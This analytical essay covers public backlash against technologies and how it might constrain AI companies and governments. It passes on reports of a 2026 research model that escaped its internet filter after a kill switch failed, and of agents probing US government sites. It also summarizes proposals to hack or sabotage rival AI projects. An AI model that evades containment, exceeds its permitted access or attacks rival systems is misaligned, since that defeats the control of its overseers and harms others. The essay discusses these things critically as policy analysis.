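| Tactic | Coercive: unlabeled soy | Coercive: secrecy, police, threats to take land | Coercive: defied city rules | Fear-inducing messaging | Often coercive: secret talks, short notice | Coercive: preemption, subpoenas | Partly coercive: many staff not told | Employers imposed machines; AI attacks vary |
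| What people feared | Side effects, lost choice, control of seed | Accidents, damage to farming | Unsafe drivers, lost taxi income | Extinction, job loss | Bills, water use, noise | Loss of state protections | Autonomous weapons, surveillance | Lost work; in 2026, extinction |
| Who bore the cost | Shoppers, farmers | Neighbors, electricity customers | Taxi drivers, Uber's own drivers | Everyone, mostly in future | Neighbors, electricity customers | States and people their laws protect | People watched or targeted | Workers |
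| Veto point | Supermarkets, national governments | Courts and states; few in France | City permits, until states overrode them | None | Zoning boards, local votes | Congress | None | None |
| Organized opponents | Yes, since the 1980s | Yes | Taxi firms, unions | Small groups | Hundreds of groups | Governors, attorneys general, nonprofits | Google staff; ChatGPT users, loosely | Secret groups; lone attackers |
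| Loyal users | Few | None | Many | Many | Many, but elsewhere | Little role | Many, but able to switch | None |
| State backing | Divided | Strong, later divided | Most US states | Divided | Divided | White House | Pentagon | Strong |
| Trigger event | BSE crisis | Police clashes, Three Mile Island | Greyball, airport strike | Hugging Face attack | Local announcements | The 2025 bill | News of the contracts | Low pay, costly bread |
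| Time until the effect | 3 years | About 6 to 20 years | Days to years | None clear after 3 years | Weeks to months | About 2 months | Days to months | Months |
| Result | Stopped | Stopped at three sites; unaffected for 20 years at the French one | Changed | Unaffected | Stopped or delayed locally; unaffected nationally | Delayed | Changed | Threshing machines delayed; AI unaffected |

### What eight cases can't prove

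Eight of the rows describe possible causes, and there are only eight cases, so a determined reader could find support for almost any theory. The AI cases also aren't independent tests, because they involve the same few companies and several of them reached their peak in the same election year.

All eight are also well known, which makes opposition look more common than it is. *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) avoided this problem by starting with communities that faced risky energy projects, whether or not anyone had protested, and found very little opposition overall. Research on protest tends to start with cases where people did protest. *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action* covered 113 studies, of which 37 claimed complete success and only 18 reported mostly failure. It called for more research on failures and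 found that the studies were inconsistent in the evidence they gave for cause and effect.

Larger collections of disputes give a rough idea of how often opponents win. Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental conflicts and defenders*, analyzed 2,743 conflicts over mines, dams, power stations and other projects around the world. Protesters had helped get the project canceled in 11% of them. Temper, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Movements Shaping Climate Futures*, used a looser measure and found that more than a quarter of 649 disputed energy projects had been canceled, suspended or delayed. Both collections leave out projects that nobody opposed, so neither figure applies to projects in general. Some of the conflicts were still going on, so the final share of cancellations could be higher. Sabotage, which has its own column in the table above, occurred in only 3% of the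 conflicts that Scheidel and colleagues analyzed.

Even a clear result may not last. Chappidi and Singh searched 2,109 reports of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned. Outside criticism contributed to about half of these decisions. They excluded other systems that returned in a new form or continued elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

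### Who could refuse

Opponents usually did well where they had formal power to block what they opposed. Peculiar's aldermen could delete data centers from the zoning code, and a few European governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU. Austin and Project Maven are exceptions. Austin's voters had a veto and used it, but Texas took it away a year later. Google's staff had no formal power over the Maven contract, but the company still gave it up.

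The exceptions make more sense under a broader rule, that opponents need a refusal from someone the developer can't overrule or easily replace. Texas could overrule Austin, but Google could not easily replace its AI researchers. Shoreham's owner overcame the county's opposition but still depended on the state for its electricity rates. This rule fits the table better partly because it is vaguer, and outsiders may not learn who was irreplaceable until the dispute is over.

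Companies can also make people easier to replace or ignore. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla argues that staff victories such as the end of Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, have become rarer. Employers now retaliate more, and some sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from workers.

### Users and choice

Loyal users protected Uber far better than chatbot users have protected data centers, possibly because voters could reject a data center and still use the chatbot. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology*, offers a more general explanation.

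Bauer compared the three technologies that had caused the most argument since 1945 and judged resistance strongest against nuclear power, weakest against computers and in between for biotechnology. A country either accepts a nuclear power station or does not, while a person can use a computer for a few tasks or for many. Bauer argues that a wide range of choices scatters resistance and may keep it from becoming a movement. He also thinks the scale of a possible disaster matters, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the range of choices.

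Bauer wrote a year before Monsanto's soy reached Europe, when modified food still seemed like a product each shopper could choose whether to buy. Once the soy was sold without labels, shoppers could no longer make that choice, and Europeans argued instead about whether to have modified food at all. AI now involves both kinds of decision, since people can decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, but a town must decide as a whole whether to accept a proposed data center.

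### When the state takes the developer's side

A government can support a developer with police, land and changes to the law. At Wyhl and Lemóniz, people came to protest against that support too. Bauer observes that repression may quiet resistance for a time but often hardens it and wins it new supporters.

At Creys-Malville, unlike in the other cases, the violence hurt the protest movement more than the government. People who blamed the state had no major party or effective court to turn to.

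Japan shows how a government can support unpopular projects without provoking a fight over each one. Aldrich's *Site Fights* used evidence from nearly 500 municipalities to show that planners deliberately sought compliant, poorly organized communities. When protests broke out anyway, agencies tended to rely on coercion and turned to financial incentives and publicity only under pressure. An earlier paper, Aldrich (2005), found that adding facilities in a community that had already accepted one was far easier than starting somewhere new. Officials also adjusted their methods to the project. According to The New Republic's *With a Mighty Hand*, they never seized land for a nuclear power station, although the law allowed it and they used such powers for dams and airports.

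These findings make it hard to measure the effects of coercion. If planners choose places where they expect little trouble, a town may stay quiet because it was already too weak to resist. Comparing it with a town that protested would then make coercion look safer than it is.

### Organizing early

Movements that existed before a trigger event generally gained the most from it, as campaigners against genetically modified crops did after the BSE crisis and West German opponents of nuclear power did after Chernobyl. Residents of the town of Peculiar, however, had no campaign until the mayor announced the data center, and they still won within ten months.

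But they did start before the developer had an approved plan, and Scheidel and colleagues' data suggest that starting early matters. When people mobilized before a project was under way, 17% of projects were cancelled, about twice the rate for later mobilizations. The rate reached 26.7% in the 101 conflicts where opponents started early, used at least ten forms of protest, went to court and filed formal objections to the environmental assessment, though lawsuits alone made no significant difference.

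Early campaigners may also have had better information and connections, and a developer loses less by dropping a plan than by abandoning a building site. Some of the gap would probably remain if researchers could account for both. But the data concern the stage of the project, so they only indirectly support the idea that a movement should organize before an accident or scandal.

### Harrison's list of refusals

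In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asks whether people have ever said no to a technology and answers that general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy as electricity did, nearly always proliferate. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that these technologies are the wrong comparison for AI, because individual inventors developed electricity and the telephone, while a few very large companies are building AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He looked instead for technologies with powerful commercial or military backers and opponents who feared serious harm.

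For each one, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the probability of the outcome. He defined protest broadly enough to include open letters. These are his main estimates.

| Outcome | Added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet | 30–60 points |
| Europe's moratorium on modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 points |
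| President Reagan's turn toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 points |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 points |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 points |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program, 1960s | 1–15 points |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 points |

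Most of these are educated guesses. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case and discloses that he had taken part in AI protests himself. The figure for modified crops is more trustworthy, because his separate study, *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. He chose cases in which protest might have contributed to restraint. He excluded the American supersonic airliner, for example, whose funding the Senate cut in 1971, because technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. His list is a good answer to Suleyman's question, since societies have refused some technologies for decades, but it can't show how often protest works.

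SCoPEx supports the broader rule about refusal. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, had no formal veto over a test flight planned for northern Sweden, but Harvard's own advisory committee suspended the flight about a month after these groups published a letter of protest. Harrison thinks universities give way more easily than companies that have invested large sums in a project.

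Germany is good evidence for organizing early. The Green Party had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement decades before the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, so Chancellor Angela Merkel faced an established rival in that year's state elections. Her government had recently extended the lives of Germany's reactors, but she reversed course after the accident, even though the extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies.

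Harrison concludes that protesters can overcome powerful corporate and strategic interests, but his lowest estimates are mostly for cases where those interests were already weakening. Swedish leaders doubted that a small nuclear arsenal would deter anyone, Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to disarm, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. Genetically modified crops are the better example of protesters beating a strong commercial interest, because worldwide sales of the seed had risen from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999.

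### Fear, coercion or cost

The reasons people give for opposing data centers suggest that material harm can provoke opposition even when there is little coercion. Uber coerced city governments, but taxi drivers and later its own drivers, who stood to lose income, were among those who fought it.

Bauer would give the developer's conduct more weight. He argues that people often resist how a technology is introduced, including deceit and exclusion from decisions, rather than the product itself. The English knitters fit this description, since they did not object to the stocking frame. But the way employers used the frames also lowered the knitters' pay, so in their case the process can't be separated from the loss of pay.

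Modified soy helps separate material costs from loss of choice as causes of opposition. It cost European shoppers almost nothing, but they still turned against it. In Harrison's account, opponents thought mainly about whether modified food was morally acceptable, and campaigners attacked Monsanto by name more than they discussed risk. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven likewise suffered none of the harms of drone warfare. So people don't need to lose money before they resist, although these two cases may be unusual in how easily people could act, by choosing other food or signing a letter. A reasonable guess is that material costs produce most of the opposition to data centers, while loss of choice mattered more in the opposition to modified crops.

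Coercion has a clearer record of provoking resistance than frightening messages from developers do. It appears in most of the table's columns, and opponents repeatedly named it as a grievance, citing missing labels, police at a building site or a federal ban on state laws. But a company can provoke resistance without being defeated by it, as Uber did. The table also lacks comparable projects that developers carried out openly, so we can't tell from it how much resistance coercion added.

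Only one column is mainly about a developer frightening people. Monsanto and the nuclear utilities tried to reassure the public. The closest precedent outside AI may be the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, held after American geneticists decided to suspend some of their own experiments until they understood the dangers. Bauer finds that the conference had little effect on the European public, and German press coverage of biotechnology peaked only in 1989. But the geneticists had no product to sell and had stopped the work that worried them, while AI companies have mostly issued their warnings and kept building. Asilomar is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat AI companies after a disaster the companies had predicted.

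## How to include backlash in forecasts of AI companies and governments

A company may expect a public outcry and still go ahead because it thinks its plan is worth more than the outcry will cost. Forecasters can make the same comparison. Suppose a company is choosing between a mild strategy, such as negotiating with a town, and a harsher one, such as asking the state to overrule the town. It will probably choose the harsher one if:

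extra gain > sum over all channels of (chance × loss × discount for delay)

The extra gain is how much more the harsher strategy would earn than the mild one. For each channel, the chance is how much the harsher strategy raises the probability that opponents will impose a loss, and the loss is the damage to the company if they do. The discount is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces later losses, since executives usually care less about a law in three years than about a building permit next month.

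### A worked example

The numbers in this example are imaginary. The unit could be $100 million, and the extra gain is 10.

| Channel | Chance | Loss | Discount for delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 0.5 | 8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Law | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Exit by customers and staff | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sabotage | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 8.7 |

The total is less than 10, so the company proceeds. Then an election brings in legislators who would punish the harsher strategy, and the chance of a costly law rises to 0.7. The expected cost of law is now 6.3 and the total is 11.4, so the company holds back. The decision changes when the chance of a law reaches about 54%, so a forecaster who is confident that the chance is well above or below that doesn't need to estimate it precisely.

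The discount can matter as much as the election. Executives who expect far more powerful AI within two years may care little about a law that takes three. If they used a discount of 0.2 for law, the total after the election would be only 7.2, and the company would proceed. Slow channels therefore restrain executives less when they expect AI to advance faster.

If voters elect legislators who will regulate AI harshly whatever a company does, the company may become more willing to use a coercive or frightening strategy, because doing so would add little to the regulation it already expects.

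The rule leaves out a good deal. Losses can overlap, since a data center that never gets a permit can't lose customers, and one channel can strengthen another, as when a boycott makes a law more likely. Executives also act on their own estimates, which may be wrong, as Uber's seem to have been in Austin. The rule is mainly useful for locating disagreements. Two forecasters who differ on whether a company will back down can use it to check whether they disagree about the permits, the law or how much the company stands to gain. Past disputes offer a starting point for estimating the chances, such as the 11% of environmental conflicts in which protesters helped get a project canceled.

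Governments also weigh the harm backlash could do them, mostly lost votes, lost court cases and angry allies. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that his reason was the American lead over China. A forecaster who looked only at polls would have missed how much he thought there was to gain from racing. A president who can't run again may also give little weight to future elections, although his party still has to care about them.

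### When rivals share the cost

A law that one company provokes usually binds the whole industry. Suppose that rivals in the example bear half the loss from the law. The company's own expected loss from the law after the election is then 3.15 instead of 6.3, and its total expected loss is 8.25. That is less than the gain of 10, so the company proceeds again, even though the expected loss to the whole industry is still 11.4. Even a law certain to pass would not stop the company, because its total loss would reach only 9.6.

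Every AI company benefits from public tolerance of AI, but each can gain by using up some of it. Overfishing is a similar problem, because each boat keeps its whole catch but shares the damage to the stock.

The same difficulty applies to safety measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for common rules that would require companies to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and says its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. The argument is sound, although it also suits a company that would rather not act alone.

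Backlash should restrain a company more when the company that provoked it bears most of the losses than when the whole industry shares them. A refused permit, a boycott of one app or a lawsuit over one accident hurts a particular company, while a national AI law affects the whole industry unless it treats companies differently. The largest company bears the largest share of any industry-wide loss, so it has the most reason to be careful, and a small newcomer has the least.

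### How companies adapt

The rule treats the decision as a choice between two strategies, but a company can often keep the harsher one and reduce the damage from backlash.

The easiest response to backlash is to change the language, as OpenAI planned to do with "compute campuses." A company can also make a generous promise and deliver a smaller version. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program it announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even the smaller version may be an improvement on having no outsiders at all. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators and still have been wrong about what they would be able to see.

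Secrecy makes opponents less likely to organize in time, but the loss is larger if they find out. A company can also avoid the backlash by moving abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its crop biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that the technology lacked acceptance in much of Europe. AI companies can move some work even more easily, because a model trained in one country can serve customers in another, but they still need chips, electricity and a government willing to host them.

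Lobbying can directly lower the chance that a law passes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against limits on development, as they already do against lighter rules, and may use their own AI systems to persuade the public. It cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

Companies that expect backlash can also hurry to act before they are restricted, which increases the conduct the public objects to, at least for a time. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees early if a protected woodpecker lived nearby, because its arrival on their land would have restricted logging. Barnett raises the similar possibility that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips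 first. A company might likewise start a large training run or begin construction before a rule takes effect.

The forecast "the company will respond to public anger" is too vague to be useful. It could come true if the company changed a name, hid a site or canceled a project. A better forecast specifies something that outsiders can check and that would cost the company money, such as the number of megawatts it gives up.

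### Planning for a "revolt"

Axios reported on October 9, 2026 that AI leaders were privately preparing for a public revolt (Curi 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

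"Revolt" was Curi's word, not a quotation from an executive. The next day, Common Dreams put it in quotation marks in the headline of *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026), which also reported Senator Bernie Sanders's demand that Congress pause advanced AI. OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi acknowledges that companies and armies plan for disasters all the time, so having a plan is weak evidence that the planners expect to need it.

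The companies' plans are more informative. According to Curi, they focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. In terms of the rule, they were trying to reduce the loss from a future law. Curi's account describes no plan to build less capable models to avoid the revolt, but it does not rule one out. Some companies had slowed down that summer for other reasons.

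### Restraint that backlash did not cause

On Friday, September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Hours later it said it had stopped training its latest models. This pause is easy to mistake for a response to public anger because of its timing. Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been front-page news less than three weeks earlier.

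The dates suggest another cause for the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a separate incident on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from that day to October 1. If that is right, OpenAI stopped training five days before it told the public, so an outcry over the announcement can't have caused the pause. OpenAI resumed training after changing how it contains its models, which now train without live internet access.

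An earlier slowdown had similar causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company paused some of its training for two weeks.

Anticipated backlash may still have contributed to the pause. OpenAI knew it would eventually have to disclose the September escape, and it would look better if it had stopped immediately than if it had carried on. But the company would have had a strong reason to stop even without outside scrutiny, because a model it could not contain threatened the company's own systems. The safety failure was probably the main reason for the pause.

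In other cases, several clues can help show whether a company is holding back because of public pressure or because of a fault. A company responding to the public will usually announce the change at once, choose something visible, and relax when attention fades. If it is responding to a fault, it is more likely to act before anyone outside knows, change the part that failed, and resume when it has fixed the problem. Some cases will fit both descriptions, and a forecaster who attributes them all to public pressure will overestimate the effect of the next backlash.

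### Three earlier forecasts

In May 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that people would come to see AI as evil and treat those who build it accordingly. He expected unemployment, AI-generated sexual content and violence to set off the reaction. Moral stigma would then drive researchers out of the field, make investors avoid it as many avoid tobacco, lead landlords and banks to refuse to serve it, and cut off legal permission. He thought this could slow AI more than the strictest regulation. He made the prediction while arguing about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2043, and expected a backlash over job losses within 5 to 20 years.

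Miller was right that opposition would become organized, and it came sooner than his range for job losses. So far, he has been mostly wrong about where it would have an effect. His triggers did not include electricity bills or land use. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since he wrote, and the leading companies can still hire. The industry's clearest defeats have come from zoning boards and local votes, the formal channels he expected to matter less than stigma. The rest of his forecast could still come true by 2043. But he called such a backlash fairly likely without giving a numerical probability, so nobody will be able to score his forecast exactly.

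*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives public opinion a smaller role. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo showing that the leading company's newest AI can't be trusted. The public is furious, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. In one ending the committee votes to continue, and in the other it slows development.

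Something like the scenario's leak already happened in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon quit Anthropic. Washington responded with meetings and bills. AI remained far less salient than in the scenario, judging by a mid-2026 poll in which 6% of voters put it among their top two issues, though that poll came before the worst news. The scenario also paid little attention to local fights over data centers. Its central judgment seems right that public fury would lead to oversight but not decide whether development continued. Reaching its figure of 20%, however, will take a very large rise in the next year.

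In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett predicts that limiting AI may get harder over time. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development stopped. He argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, the immediate drawbacks of limiting it will become more obvious to voters. People may also value AI companions or medical advances, or believe promises of future benefits. He considers this dependence on AI difficult to reverse. He thinks governments could reverse AI companies' political influence more easily, but that the dependence and the influence reinforce each other.

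The system Barnett describes would ban training above a certain amount of computing power but let people keep using the models they already had, which would remove much of the reason for users to object. The system depends on acting before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments can find the sites where models are trained far more easily than the sites where they are run. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes only a few.

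The evidence for popular dependence is weak so far, since Americans have not become less concerned about AI as they have used chatbots more. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could offset public support for AI. Economic dependence is a stronger reason to worry. Curi reports that the companies' planners expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster but to meet serious obstacles. One obstacle is that so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. A government would then have to choose between a backlash from investors and workers if it restrained AI and one from frightened voters if it didn't.

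### Whether disasters produce political will

Some people who want AI regulated expect a "warning shot," a survivable disaster frightening enough to make governments act. Research by the political scientist Thomas Birkland gives this idea some support. He found that "focusing events," such as earthquakes and oil spills, can push an issue onto the political agenda and mobilize interest groups, though the effect varied with the type of event and how well organized the groups were. After a disaster, politicians also no longer have to ask voters to make sacrifices to prevent something that has never happened, which is the hardest part of their case.

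One campaigner for a pause objects that the cause of a disaster isn't obvious to the public. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and decides to let thousands of patients die. The first hospital reports a power failure and the second blames a software update. Relatives suspect murder, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. On this view, people will recognize a warning only if somebody has already taught them what to look for, so campaigners should do the same work whether or not they expect a disaster.

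Near misses are even harder to learn from, because people can see the same incident as an AI that tried to do harm and nearly succeeded or as a bug that engineers quickly fixed. Many industrial accidents follow a series of small failures that staff had stopped noticing because none had caused serious harm.

A third group thinks that no disaster is necessary. Job losses could create the will to act, and so could a clear explanation, especially if politicians grasp that a catastrophe would kill them too. They point out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. But those governments mostly responded by trying to build the bomb first, which is not what AI campaigners want.

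The incidents of 2026 are only a partial test, because none of them killed anyone or cut off anybody's electricity. They show what near misses can do, and leave open the effect of a real disaster. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from August, describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and lawmakers stepping up work on a bill to require an "AI Kill Switch." According to Curi, the bill had supporters in both parties and some in the industry, although experts questioned whether anyone could switch off all AI systems. Companies responded to the incidents faster than Congress, which had not passed the bill by early December.

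People who think a disaster will change everything often multiply too few probabilities. Suppose, again with imaginary numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a serious AI disaster within a year. If one happens, there is a 60% chance that the public blames AI, then a 50% chance that Congress passes a law in response, and then a 50% chance that the law limits the development of powerful models rather than, for example, funding better cybersecurity. The chance of all four is 7.5%. Organized groups with a bill ready could raise the last two probabilities considerably, because officials who had already met them and knew what they wanted would have something to vote on while people were still paying attention.

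A disaster could also push policy the other way. A government might respond to an AI cyberattack by building stronger AI for defense, or by taking over the leading project and running it in secret. Forecasters should therefore consider both whether political will is likely to emerge and which proposals will be ready when it does.

### Forcibly stopping rival projects

A pivotal act is a proposed one-time use of advanced AI to change the world decisively. In the most discussed version, the first team to build a safe and very powerful AI uses it to shut down every other project. Nobody has tried this, so there is no record of how the public or governments would react. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Andrew Critch, 2022) lists ways the team might do it, including hacking competitors and destroying their data, wrecking their chips with tiny robots, flooding the media with campaigns to get them closed,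 and threatening them until they stop.

The ordinary channels would hardly deter a team that believed in the plan. If its members thought the alternative was human extinction, they might put the gain at 1,000 on the scale of the earlier example, where the four losses add up to 38 even if all are certain and immediate. If the plan succeeded, courts and customers might also be unable to penalize the team. Backlash could still matter earlier, while the team needed other people's cooperation to hire staff, raise money and buy chips.

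Critch, an AI safety researcher, concentrates on that earlier period and argues that the intention does harm even if the act never takes place. A project with such a plan must hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and they will struggle to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with one another. When staff leave, they take the secret with them. Rival companies learn that somebody may invade their property, and they begin to fear for their physical safety. Each then has more reason to race and take risks, because the winner may take everything. A team that did get a powerful AI would feel pressure to use it before others could stop the team.

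Critch agrees that advanced AI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. These premises lead some people to favor the plan, but he denies that they require the first team to attack the others. The team could instead show its alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Critch thinks humanity should have tools for destroying dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not build or control them. He wrote that the leading companies did not support pivotal acts in 2022.

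Commenters replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without showing that the alternatives were easier. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one wrote. Another pointed out that governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its risks are much easier to understand than those of AI and far less money depends on it. This commenter thought a single team was so much more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together that Critch's objections hardly mattered.

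The commenters correctly point out that Critch did not make the comparison, but they also leave it out. A team that melted its rivals' chips would make every government on Earth its enemy, and factories could replace the chips. To keep the factories closed, the team might have to defeat or control the world's armed forces. An AI able to do that safely could be as hard to build as the one the plan was meant to buy time for.

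Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted two months later, suggests reaching the same goal through many steps by many people and institutions. This would take more coordination, he writes, but nobody would have to take such extreme risks. A comment on Critch's second post summarizes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Barnett works. Yudkowsky thought that Critch's example, an "immune system" for AI, would also require steps that the public now considers unacceptable. If so, the gradual route would meet backlash too, although its supporters could answer opponents openly along the way.

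Companies have since unintentionally tested Critch's alternative. In 2026 they showed officials and the public what their models could do, or disclosed what the models had done. Governments did not respond with binding limits, which supports the pessimists' view. But the companies' leaders began asking for shared rules, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed to exchange information about AI dangers. Both developments would have been unlikely if people had known that one company was planning to attack the others.

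### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states would have much more power than protesters to stop a bid for control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seems about to gain an overwhelming advantage through superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual tasks), its rivals threaten to disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. The threat is meant to deter every country from seeking such an advantage.

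A forecaster should enter this separately from public backlash, because it could operate against a project that was popular at home. It also changes the other side of the rule by making the attempt less likely to succeed, which shrinks the gain executives can expect.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main objections to the proposal. One is that the threat may not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. They reply that threats can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defenses. Another objection is that nobody can say exactly what would trigger an attack. They suggest AI research that runs with no people involved as the trigger, and add that deterrence has often worked without precise limits. A third is that such research could produce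 superintelligence in days, too fast for rivals to react. They reply that, according to most projections, it would take months or years.

The dispute also turns on whether nuclear deterrence is a good model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the comparison with a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

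Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. With hypothetical values of 100 for D and 10 for I, the prize must be worth 120 when π is 0.5, and 1,000 when π is 0.1. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting the safer choice. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates its rivals completely, and everyone suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. There is therefore no credible threat of retaliation and no safety in waiting, so each side rushes.

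Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, since the sabotage comes before anyone has won. The formula is consistent with that, but it makes MAIM depend entirely on whether sabotage stays possible. Large data centers are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most AI companies have poor security. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which welcomes deterrence because it slows both sides down, warns that AI projects may become resistant to hacking and other covert attacks. Missiles would then be the only credible threat left, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

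A country in the lead could instead try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might persuade adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if AI gave it the power to, so that they would have less reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a promise would be enough, since Russia would not be reassured by American promises. A promise that other countries could check would reassure them more, and several of these proposals, including Barnett's, involve inspection.

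A company planning to stop its rivals by force would have to fear its own government as well as foreign ones. Any of these governments could seize or destroy its computers on suspicion alone, without waiting for voters to become angry. A forecast for this strategy should therefore depend mostly on how soon governments would find out and what they could still do about it, and only slightly on polls.
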